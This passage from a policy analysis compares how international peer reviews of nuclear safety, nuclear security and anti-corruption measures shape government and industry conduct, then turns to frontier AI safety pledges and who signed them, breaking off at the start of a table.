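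### What the IAEA's success figure measures

Mühleberg's result is typical. The IAEA analysed the 35 follow-up missions it ran between 2012 and 2018 and found that operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95 per cent of findings. By comparison, Spain had fully or partly carried out about half of the OECD bribery group's recommendations after three years.

The figure is better evidence than most of the UPR's implementation data, because reviewers return to the plant and judge the progress themselves. But it combines finished and unfinished work, so a plant that had completed a third of its improvements and made a good start on the rest would score 100 per cent.

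It also covers only plants that invited the reviewers back. The IAEA runs six to eight OSART missions a year. If it kept up that rate for all seven years, it ran 42 to 56 main missions, compared with 35 follow-ups. The two sets don't match exactly, because follow-ups come later, but a fair number of plants may have had no second visit, and those plants could have made less progress.

Even a complete set of follow-ups could not show what would have happened without the missions, since managers may already have planned the work or the national regulator may have demanded it. A better test would compare plants that had just hosted a mission with similar plants still waiting for one, using a measure they all already record, such as unplanned shutdowns. If both groups improved equally, the missions would account for little of the improvement.

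The percentage also gives every finding the same weight, so a company can resolve nearly all of them and still have its most important safety work left to do. When a team returned to Rosenergoatom, the company that runs Russia's nuclear plants, only two findings from its 2018 review needed substantially more work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one concerned serious injuries and deaths among workers and the other concerned guidelines for managing severe accidents.

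### Reviews that governments have to undergo

Governments have less choice under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996. Every three years, each member must report on how it meets its obligations, answer written questions from other members and defend its report at a meeting in Vienna. For the meeting planned for March 2020, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own review body.

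These meetings include governments that might never invite a mission. But the reviewers work from documents and presentations rather than plant visits, and the treaty keeps their debates confidential. Japan took part in these reviews before 2011, so they do not guarantee that a serious weakness will be found.

The European Union goes further. A 2009 directive requires member states to assess their nuclear safety laws and regulators at least every ten years and to invite an international peer review of them. Many states use an IRRS mission for this. In 2014, after the Fukushima accident, the EU added joint reviews of a single safety topic at least every six years. The first, which began in 2017, examined how operators manage ageing equipment, and the second examined fire protection.

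The EU rule removes one source of the selection effect, because a government with a weak regulator can't avoid review. But the rule doesn't give reviewers the power to order changes, and a government can invite them as required and still disagree with their recommendations.

### What the 2007 mission told Japan

In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. Japan had asked for a review of power plant safety that left out radiation protection. A smaller team had visited in February to go through NISA's self-assessment. The main team interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant.

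NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Some NISA officials had joined the ministry after university and expected to move between its departments throughout their careers. But the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes NISA as "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion, and suggested only that future legislation could make NISA's independence clearer. The team relied heavily on the text of the law, so its finding was closer to one of compliance on paper than in practice.

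The team also recorded that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to withstand. The authorities considered their preventive measures sufficient, and operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to them. This suggestion would fall in category 2 of the five-point scale used for UPR recommendations, which includes requests to continue an existing effort.

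The team was firmer about inspections, recommending that inspectors be able to enter a site, question people and see documents at any time. By law, they could inspect only at certain times, and otherwise their access depended partly on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team also found that Japan had usually not acted on accidents abroad. After feedwater pipes burst and a cooling sump clogged at foreign plants, Japan took prompt action only once similar risks appeared at its own.

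The team gave high priority to five matters, including the division of work between NISA and another safety body, a staffing plan and NISA's management system. Inspectors' access, NISA's independence and severe accidents were not among the five. A minister who read only the summary would have learned that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework that was still improving.

The mild wording was partly deliberate. The IAEA described an IRRS mission as a "mutual learning mechanism" that accepts different ways of organising a regulator. This approach helps regulators speak openly with foreign colleagues, but it also makes it harder for those colleagues to say that the way a regulator is organised is wrong as a whole.

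Japan did not act even on the firm recommendation about inspections, as Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later mission, acknowledged to reporters (Claims Journal, 2016). The government also did not invite the IAEA back for a follow-up on the 2007 review before the accident.

### Fukushima and the second review

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down. In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government acknowledged that NISA's lack of independence from the ministry had made it harder to respond quickly.

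A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi accident was man-made and that the authorities and the plant's owner, TEPCO, could have foreseen and prevented it. It found that regulators had served the industry's interests, and it criticised the decision to leave preparation for severe accidents to the operators. A separate government inquiry faulted TEPCO and the regulators for being unprepared for such a large tsunami.

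An IAEA team that visited Japan after the accident called for a regulator whose independence was secure in all circumstances. The agency's advice in 2007 had been much weaker, although The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) states that it was the same. The 2007 team had judged NISA independent enough and asked for little more than clearer legislation.

Even if Japan had followed all the advice from the 2007 mission, the Fukushima Daiichi accident might still have happened. The mission had not examined the plant's tsunami defences, and giving inspectors free access would not have raised the sea wall. Binding rules on severe accidents might have helped more, for example by making TEPCO install backup power where a flood could not reach it, but the reviewers had not asked for them. The team had noticed this serious gap and not pressed the point, so Japan's failure to act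 explains only part of what went wrong with the review.

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) outside the industry ministry. New rules in 2013 made preparation for severe accidents compulsory. These reforms are far more likely to have resulted from the accident and the inquiries that followed than from a five-year-old peer review.

A second IRRS team visited in January 2016. The IAEA praised Japan for quickly setting up an independent regulator with more powers, and the NRA for using the lessons of the accident. But inspectors still could not move freely. Philippe Jamet, who had spoken at the close of the 2007 mission as an IAEA director, told reporters that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want" at any time and at any plant. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports that the team suggested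 changing the law to allow more effective inspections.

This time Japan acted on the advice. The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority assigned a new office to design a different inspection system and prepare the legal changes. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and the new system began in April 2020, more than twelve years after the first team had recommended freer inspections. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, reported that a follow-up team came in early 2020 to check progress.

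The IAEA gave Japan much the same advice on inspections in 2007 and 2016, but by 2016 Japan had a regulator, the NRA, that wanted stronger powers and a public that had seen what weak regulation could lead to. The second mission may have sped up the reform and helped the NRA argue for it, much as the OECD's reports helped British officials after the BAE scandal.

The accident also changed the missions. Governments asked for OSART reviews more often, and the IAEA gave more attention to accident management and safety culture, meaning how seriously people at every level take safety. In September 2011, IAEA members agreed on an action plan that strongly encouraged them to host regular reviews and follow-ups but kept both voluntary.

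### Judging security without learning the secrets

Information that would help a reviewer judge a nuclear site's security would also help an attacker. Frontier AI developers have a comparable reason to keep outsiders away from model weights. The IAEA has nevertheless persuaded many governments to let foreign experts review their nuclear security. By 2023, 60 states had hosted 100 IPPAS missions, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*.

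Stephan Bayer of Australia's nuclear safeguards office has served on, led and hosted IPPAS missions. In *IPPAS Missions*, he writes that a team usually has five to eight members and stays for two weeks. The team spends the first four or five days hearing presentations, interviewing people and visiting sites, and the rest writing the report. The host may have only 12 to 24 hours to comment on the first draft.

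The host controls what the team can see. Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the government approves each expert before the visit and decides which sensitive information to provide. The experts sign a confidentiality undertaking and follow the host's rules for handling notes. Before the team leaves the country, an IAEA official must collect any sensitive material and destroy or return it. The IAEA gives the host one copy of the final report and keeps another, which it cannot share without the government's permission.

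Suppose, to simplify, that a site's fences and doors would delay an intruder for eight minutes after an alarm. Armed guards would arrive before the intruder reached the nuclear material if they took six minutes, but not if they took ten. The review team may not learn the length of the delay or the guards' response time. It may also not see the "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to resist.

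The IAEA accepts that a team may therefore be unable to assess how effective a site's protection is. Reviewers instead examine how the host assesses it. They can ask who measured the guards' response time, how often the host repeats the test and what happened after a failed exercise. If the host agrees, they can also watch an exercise. These checks can expose an operator that never tests its guards. They are less likely to expose one that runs regular tests but miscalculates how long its barriers would delay an intruder, because the team can't check the calculation.

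Bayer says that team members should accept the host's information at face value because they are advisers, not inspectors. This is sensible when a government wants advice, since it has little reason to mislead its advisers. The same practice would be a serious weakness in a review meant to convince other governments, because the reviewed state might gain from hiding a problem.

IAEA teams can visit sensitive sites despite the need for secrecy, and states can publish parts of the resulting reports. In 2011, a team visited Britain's Sellafield nuclear complex and Barrow, a port used to transport nuclear material, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security*. Australia published the report on its 2013 mission after removing sensitive details.

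Bayer found the preparation useful too, because it was the first time Australia had compiled a comprehensive account of its nuclear security. When a team returned in 2017, some recommendations were still in progress, some had turned into new ones, and Australia had rejected others. He says the same happened in other countries. A follow-up report that lists rejected advice is more informative than one that only counts successes, but outsiders see it only if the host publishes it.

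The IAEA has also kept a database of good practices from these missions since 2016, adding each example only with the host's permission. Other governments can therefore learn what worked without finding out where a site is vulnerable, but they learn much less about what failed.

### How the nuclear industry reviews itself

American utilities created INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Each had a reason to care about the others' safety, since another accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. In *Hostages of Each Other*, named for this shared risk, Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation.

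After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO reviewed each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 included permanent staff, employees on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and people from other utilities who joined for a single review. The team spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing the report.

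INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

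This gave senior managers a personal reason to follow safety closely. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that the head of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of his coal units. The people criticized at INPO's meeting could order changes and pay for them, whereas a delegate to the OECD bribery group may go home and find that no minister is interested.

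INPO's grades could also affect what utilities paid for insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage and lost power through a company they jointly owned, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The oil spill commission reports that the insurer could visit INPO's offices at least once a year to look at the grades but could not take copies. It charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever chosen to leave.

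The commission called this a "tremendous financial incentive", but it did not say how large the discount was, so the incentive is hard to compare with the cost of improving a plant. The public never sees the grades, whereas FATF publishes its grey list. Market pressure can therefore work without publication if whoever sets the price can see the result.

*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, points out that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. But the NRC does, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's reviewers reported persistent safety problems from 1984 onwards, including workers asleep on the job, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant. Peer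 criticism contributed to several senior executives losing their jobs in 1988, but this happened only after the NRC had closed the plant.

American plants have become more efficient and have had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since INPO began work. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every US nuclear utility belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group, and the NRC changed its methods over the same period. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC alongside INPO.

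The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has argued that INPO's plant inspections are sometimes not rigorous enough and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for its work. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO now relies less on occasional visits alone. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that all the plants it covers have reported the same data for about three years. INPO uses these data to place each plant in one of four categories and gives weaker plants more attention. Just under 70 per cent of plants are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO aims for 90 per cent by 2030. INPO can therefore spot problems between reviews, whereas an OSART team may not return to a plant for years.

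WANO does similar work worldwide. Nuclear operators founded it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it works through regional centres, including one in Atlanta that INPO helps run. INPO's staff have been helping WANO introduce continuous monitoring, but it has different resources from INPO and has to work with operators under many national regulators.

Information shared within the industry doesn't always reach the regulator. The 2007 IRRS team found that Japanese operators could learn about foreign incidents through WANO and INPO, but NISA and its technical support body could not see this material. Operators may report mistakes to one another more openly if the regulator isn't watching, but in Japan the regulator's lack of access left the officials responsible for acting on foreign lessons with less information than the companies they supervised.

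Industry reviews can continue when relations between governments break down. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities left WANO's Moscow centre and joined the one in Paris. Gallier reports that INPO sent staff to help the Paris centre handle the additional plants, and that WANO is setting up another centre in Shanghai.

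## Which features went with real changes in conduct

FATF and the UPR differ in nearly every feature that might matter, so comparing their results can't show which feature explains the difference. Comparisons within one regime are more informative, because the subject and the members stay roughly the same. The next best comparison is between regimes that review the same subject. Three of them deal with corruption: the OECD bribery group, the review under the UN Convention against Corruption, and the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

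### Three reviews of corruption

Nearly every country has joined the UN Convention against Corruption. As well as foreign bribery, it covers the prevention of corruption, criminal law, cooperation between countries and the recovery of stolen money. Since 2010, experts from two other countries have reviewed each member. The reviewed state decides which outside groups the reviewers may consult and has to agree to the report, which the other members never discuss.

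GRECO, which has reviewed European countries and the United States since 2000, is stricter. Its experts always visit the country under review, and like the OECD bribery group, it can adopt a report over that country's objections. The country then has 18 months to report on its progress. GRECO judges whether it has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and if the results are poor, GRECO keeps checking. Unlike the OECD group, however, GRECO needs the country's permission to publish.

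*The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen, 2018) examines how much authority each of the three reviews had, meaning how far participants thought it right to defer to it. That depends on whether they consider its purpose appropriate, its procedures fair and its results useful. In 2015, Hortense Jongen asked 558 officials involved in the reviews for their views, and 272 replied. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

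| | UN convention review | GRECO | OECD bribery group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the country | Optional | Required | Required since Phase 2 |
| Full report published | If the state agrees | If the state agrees, which it nearly always does | Always |
| Later checks | Voluntary reporting | Repeated | Repeated |
| Puts peer pressure on states | 2.30 | 2.69 | 2.92 |
| Puts public pressure on states | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
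| Gives an accurate picture | 2.68 | 3.07 | 2.96 |
| Free of political bias | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.44 |
| Promotes learning | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

Jongen concluded that GRECO had the most authority. The OECD group exerted the most peer pressure, but participants also considered it the most politically biased. Some attributed the bias to the United States, which sends large delegations, prepares thoroughly and sits on the group's management committee. Several added that American involvement enabled the group to put pressure on reluctant governments. GRECO uses similar procedures, so some of the OECD group's extra pressure may come from American power.

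The survey has limits as a guide to design. Differences between the reviews account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in participants' answers about peer pressure. On some questions, where participants came from mattered more. The three reviews' average scores for learning are almost identical, but African delegates gave the UN review 3.20 and Western Europeans gave it 2.50. Many Western Europeans also knew GRECO or the OECD group and found the UN review disappointing by comparison, while for most African states it was the only anti-corruption review they took part in. The survey measured opinions, and Jongen did not test whether states that think highly of a review follow its advice more often.

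### Precise demands

For their UN panel paper, Carraro and Jongen compared six reviews: those of the UN convention, the Organization of American States, the OECD bribery group and FATF, plus two on tax. They found no design that would suit every subject, but advised reviewers to make recommendations as specific as possible. Delegates told them that step-by-step instructions helped most, and that unrealistic demands caused frustration and sometimes led governments to do nothing.

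The most direct test of specific recommendations seems to contradict this advice, because it found that states in the UPR were least likely to act on them. But specific recommendations usually require more of states, so the comparison doesn't show that precise wording itself makes states less likely to act. A fair test would present the same demand to similar governments, worded precisely for some and vaguely for others. None of the four regimes has tried this.

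GRECO's fourth round of reviews, on corruption among members of parliament, judges and prosecutors, relied on non-binding standards. Some delegates told Jongen that GRECO's standards were vague and that they had to argue at length about the minimum a country should do. Even so, the Council of Europe reports that by the end of 2025, states had fully or partly carried out almost 90 per cent of the recommendations from that round. Vague standards evidently do not prevent reform on paper, perhaps partly because GRECO turns them into specific recommendations for each country.

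A review can also specify precisely what result a government must achieve while staying flexible about the method. The OECD bribery group and the Organization of American States accept different legal arrangements as long as they serve the same purpose. This makes sense where legal systems differ, but reviewers must know enough to tell whether an unfamiliar arrangement works.

### Visits, grades and publication

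Visits give reviewers better evidence. One of the tax reviews covered by Carraro and Jongen has no visits and instead asks other governments what they know about the country. In its 2017 report on how tax authorities exchange information about rulings, none of the 44 countries reviewed received comments from more than ten governments, although the programme had 127 members. Working without visits is faster, so this review can take place every year. Visits are optional in the UN convention review, and one UN official told Jongen that "we are at the mercy of the state party under review."

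There is much less evidence that visits change conduct. The OECD group introduced them in Phase 2, years before the change in bribery that Jensen and Malesky measured in Vietnam, and shortened them in Phase 3. Introducing visits therefore can't explain why companies changed their conduct around 2010, though the visits may have made the later reviews more credible. Researchers could compare UN convention members that accepted a visit with those that refused, but any difference might not come from the visits, because states that welcome reviewers are probably more willing to reform anyway.

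Grades have a mixed record. The Global Forum, which reviews whether tax authorities share information with one another on request, publishes one of four main overall grades for each jurisdiction. Of the 62 jurisdictions it had graded twice by April 2020, 12 got a higher grade the second time, 13 got a lower one and 37 got the same one. The second round also checked whether authorities could find out who really owns a company, so some jurisdictions may have had to improve just to keep their grade. Still, these figures are not evidence that a published grade leads to a better one next time.

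One reason may be that nearly everyone passes. Of the 126 jurisdictions with a grade, 111 were at least "largely compliant", some provisionally. Grades probably matter more when a bad one has consequences, as in FATF, where poor grades can start the process that leads to the grey list. Comparing countries just above and just below FATF's thresholds, which would have almost the same grades, would help show how much the threat of listing adds. Carraro and Jongen also warn that a grade leaves out context. Pagani thought that ranking countries that have not accepted the rules could turn a review into a diplomatic quarrel.

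The UN convention's rules forbid any ranking. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaign groups named after the convention's initials, has long wanted states to be required to publish their full reports. Its *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism to increase transparency* (2022) counted 97 states that had published their full reports from the first cycle of reviews and 27 that had published those from the second. Many second-cycle reviews were unfinished at the time, so the lower number doesn't prove that states had become more secretive. The Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2025) reports that in Spain a court had to order the government to release even the self-assessment it had written for the reviewers.

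In Jongen's survey, GRECO and the OECD group scored the same for public pressure, although only the OECD group can publish without a country's permission. The UN convention review, which publishes much less, scored lower. This suggests that actual publication matters more than the formal right to publish. But GRECO relies on a custom of allowing publication, which any member could break. GRECO's *25th General Activity Report (2024)* (2025) bases its findings on published reports alone, so a state that withheld an embarrassing report would also make the overall results look better. Removing states' power to block publication would at least prevent this.

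The OECD group was already publishing its reports before 2010, just as it was already making visits, so publication alone can't explain the change in companies' conduct either. It may still have helped, because Japanese and South Korean firms improved even though their governments prosecuted almost nobody. That suggests reputation mattered, and confidential reports could hardly have affected reputations.

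### Checking again

GRECO has made progress by asking states the same questions repeatedly. In its fifth round, which covers central governments and law enforcement, states had fully or partly carried out 63 per cent of the recommendations for central governments by the end of 2024 and 69.6 per cent a year later. For law enforcement, the share rose from 71.7 to 77.2 per cent.

GRECO itself judges the progress, but without a comparison group we can't tell from the figures how much of it the checks caused. Governments finish more reforms over time whether or not anyone checks on them. GRECO's procedure also pushes the figures up, because the group normally stops checking countries that have done enough and keeps returning to the others. GRECO reports that reform took up to nine years in some of the countries with poor results.

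Compliance rates also depend heavily on whether partial progress counts. The *GRECO UK 5th round addendum to the second compliance report* describes the United Kingdom's position in March 2025, when GRECO ended its checks. The country had satisfactorily carried out eight of the 12 recommendations from 2017 and partly carried out three. Its compliance rate was therefore 67 per cent counting only full implementation, or 92 per cent including partial implementation.

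GRECO sometimes claims more credit than its evidence supports. It asked Switzerland to make political funding more transparent at the federal level. The number of cantons with rules on transparency in political funding then rose from two in 2011 to seven. GRECO says this shows its influence, although its procedure was not aimed at the cantons. The increase could equally mean that Swiss opinion was changing anyway, in which case the federal reform might have happened without GRECO.

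Most of these results also concern compliance on paper. Nearly all GRECO member states now require members of parliament to declare their assets. But GRECO found that checks on the declarations remain weak, and that some of the bodies responsible for the checks lack resources or have not started work.

Denmark shows what can happen when a government isn't interested. In August 2025, six years after its fifth-round evaluation, it had satisfactorily carried out two of GRECO's 14 recommendations, partly carried out one and not carried out the other 11, according to eucrim's *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports*. Irish Legal News' *Denmark* reports that GRECO responded to this record by asking the Council of Europe's Secretary General to write to the Danish foreign minister. Denmark has money and capable officials, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. It also has an excellent reputation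 for clean government, which a critical GRECO report may do little to damage.

The best evidence that repeated review affects conduct comes from the OECD bribery group. In 2009, the group adopted a permanent cycle of reviews to follow Phase 2 (OECD 2019). Companies could then expect scrutiny of their home governments to continue, and bribery by member-state firms in Vietnam fell relative to bribery by other firms. But other things changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the Vietnamese data how much of the decline came from the permanent cycle.

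The UN convention review may soon provide another test. During the first two cycles, states could voluntarily report what they had done after their reviews. By September 2019, 145 of 169 had given some information, but often only in a diplomatic note or a speech. In December 2025 the convention's members agreed on a second phase, with reviews starting in 2027. The UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* explains that these reviews will cover progress on the earlier recommendations, many of which are 10 to 15 years old. Reporting progress after the new reviews and publishing the full report will both still be voluntary. If reforms speed up as the new reviews approach, follow-up will be a more plausible cause than publication, because the rules on publication will hardly have changed.

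The members planned to adopt the detailed documents for the new phase at a special session in November 2026, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents* (2026). The Coalition wants more demanding follow-up and cites the UPR as a model, but Carraro and Jongen list the UPR among the reviews that lack a system for follow-up. They disagree partly about what should count as follow-up. In the UPR, other governments can ask what happened, but, unlike in GRECO, nobody has to establish whether the answer is true.

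More checking also adds work for the governments under review. In 2015, Nepal was preparing for its UPR while reporting to three UN treaty bodies, which stretched the responsible ministry section to its limit. Carraro and Jongen found that countries in several financial reviews often sent information late or incomplete. Beyond some point, extra reviews may take time from the officials who are supposed to carry out the reforms.

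### Costs that someone else imposes

FATF provides the strongest evidence for any of the six features, because listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing much faster than unlisted ones within the same regime. The action plans that came with listing may explain part of the difference, but Morse's finding about countries that depend on cross-border banking suggests the expected cost mattered too.

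The evidence about conduct is weaker. In Vietnam, firms whose home governments had enforced the OECD ban improved more than other member-state firms, but the difference could be due to chance.

The UN convention review provides a rough comparison. Carraro and Jongen point out that it includes large exporting countries outside the OECD group, and it began in 2010, as did the OECD group's third phase. In Vietnam, bribery rose after 2010 among firms from outside the OECD group, including some from Singapore, which is a member of the UN convention. If the UN review had restrained companies as much as the OECD's did, bribery by the two groups of firms should not have diverged so much. But other firms came from Taiwan, which isn't a UN member and so takes no part in the UN review, and the UN reviewers may not have reached Singapore by then. The comparison suggests that a review without follow-up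 or consequences has less effect, but it is far from proof.

However, GRECO's results suggest that many reforms on paper don't require outside penalties. Its members passed codes of conduct, disclosure rules and lobbying laws without any threat from banks or foreign prosecutors. Most were European democracies that already broadly accepted the standards. Outside penalties are probably most useful where a government would otherwise refuse to reform, as Denmark has largely done.

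### What the comparison can't separate

Treating each of the six features as simply present or absent gives 64 possible combinations, but only a handful of regimes have a long record, and their features tend to occur together. The OECD group and FATF gather their own evidence, publish their reports, check repeatedly and have someone to impose consequences for failure. The UN convention review does little of this. If the two stricter reviews achieve more, the difference could come from any one of these features or from several together.

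The strict regimes also have powerful backers and narrower subjects than the UPR. FATF's procedure, if applied to all of human rights without the backing of the G7 or the banks, might achieve no more than the UPR does.

Governments also did not choose these designs at random. Several African and Asia-Pacific delegates told Jongen that fewer states would have joined the UN convention review if visits and publication had been compulsory. If they were right, stricter rules would have left only the more willing states in the review, and it would have looked more effective even if it had not influenced any of them.

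GRECO's fourth round gives some evidence of what matters besides the design of a review. The same reviewers made recommendations about members of parliament, judges and prosecutors in the same countries, and followed them up in the same way. By the end of 2025, states had still not carried out 15.5 per cent of the recommendations about members of parliament, compared with 8.6 per cent for judges and 5.7 per cent for prosecutors. Denmark had satisfactorily carried out both of its recommendations on judges and prosecutors but none of the four on members of parliament. The gap may reflect differences in how hard the recommendations were to carry out. But parliaments have to pass most of the rules that bind their own members, so the pattern also suggests that a review achieves least when the people who must act would lose by acting.

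The American pause on foreign bribery enforcement in 2025 could eventually help show how much the threat of American prosecution and the OECD group's review each contributed to the earlier improvement, because the threat weakened while the review procedure stayed the same. If bribery by other members' firms then rises relative to bribery by firms from outside the group, the improvement was probably due in large part to American prosecutors. If it doesn't, the case for the review will be stronger. More enforcement by other members would make the result harder to interpret.

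The table grades the evidence for each feature, separately for compliance on paper and in practice. "Absent" means that no test described here isolates the feature's effect, though the feature may still work.

| Feature | Best available test | Compliance on paper | Compliance in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | Specific and vague recommendations within the UPR, which differ in difficulty as well | Suggestive, mainly from delegates' own accounts | Absent |
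| Evidence gathered on site | The OECD group before and after it introduced visits, which nobody has studied for this purpose | Absent | Absent |
| Graded results | Global Forum grades in two successive rounds; FATF grades that can lead to listing | Suggestive, where a bad grade has consequences | Absent |
| Publication the state can't block | FATF's public list; the reputations of Japanese and South Korean firms in Vietnam | Suggestive | Suggestive |
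| Cost imposed by someone else | Countries on and off FATF's list; firms in Vietnam from member states that did and did not enforce the ban | Strong, though listing also brings an action plan | Suggestive |
| Repeated follow-up | GRECO's yearly progress; bribery before and after the OECD group's third phase | Suggestive | Suggestive, because other things changed in 2010 too |

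## What frontier AI pledges promise and who could be held to them

The closest thing to a shared standard for frontier AI is a small set of voluntary texts, most of them promises by companies. The texts overlap a good deal, but no two have the same signatories.

### The texts and who signed them

Companies made their most demanding pledges in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. The framework has to state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. The company also has to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it can't keep a risk below its threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

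In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers as part of their Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 the OECD has invited companies to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code. It publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true, so this is self-reporting rather than review.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "commitments that are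 voluntary" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

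Both governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It commits them to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training.

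Press reports of who signed differ from the official list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The Dutch government's list has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, though his government did not sign.

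The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, asks for new commitments. Its signatories, with the Norwegian and Finnish leaders listed first, want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside evaluators to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification", set standards, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No company signed, and the governments that signed committed only to asking for these measures.

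In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. No government, including those of the United States and China, has bound itself to his proposal.

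| Text | Who signed or took part | Major absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies after later additions, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and three Chinese developers | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Hiroshima reporting, first round, 2025 | 20 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers |
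| White House accord, September 2026 | The US president; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Microsoft, Amazon; every foreign company and government |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, as first published | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | United States, China; Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI |

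The Chinese government has been the most consistently absent, having signed none of these texts. Three of the country's companies signed in Seoul, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. The US government has signed only the accord it arranged.

### Five statements a reviewer could check

A promise is checkable if an outsider can say in advance what would count as breaking it. Much of the language in these texts fails that test. A reviewer could still extract five reasonably firm statements from them, though no single text contains all five in a firm form.

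| Statement | Seoul | Hiroshima code | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
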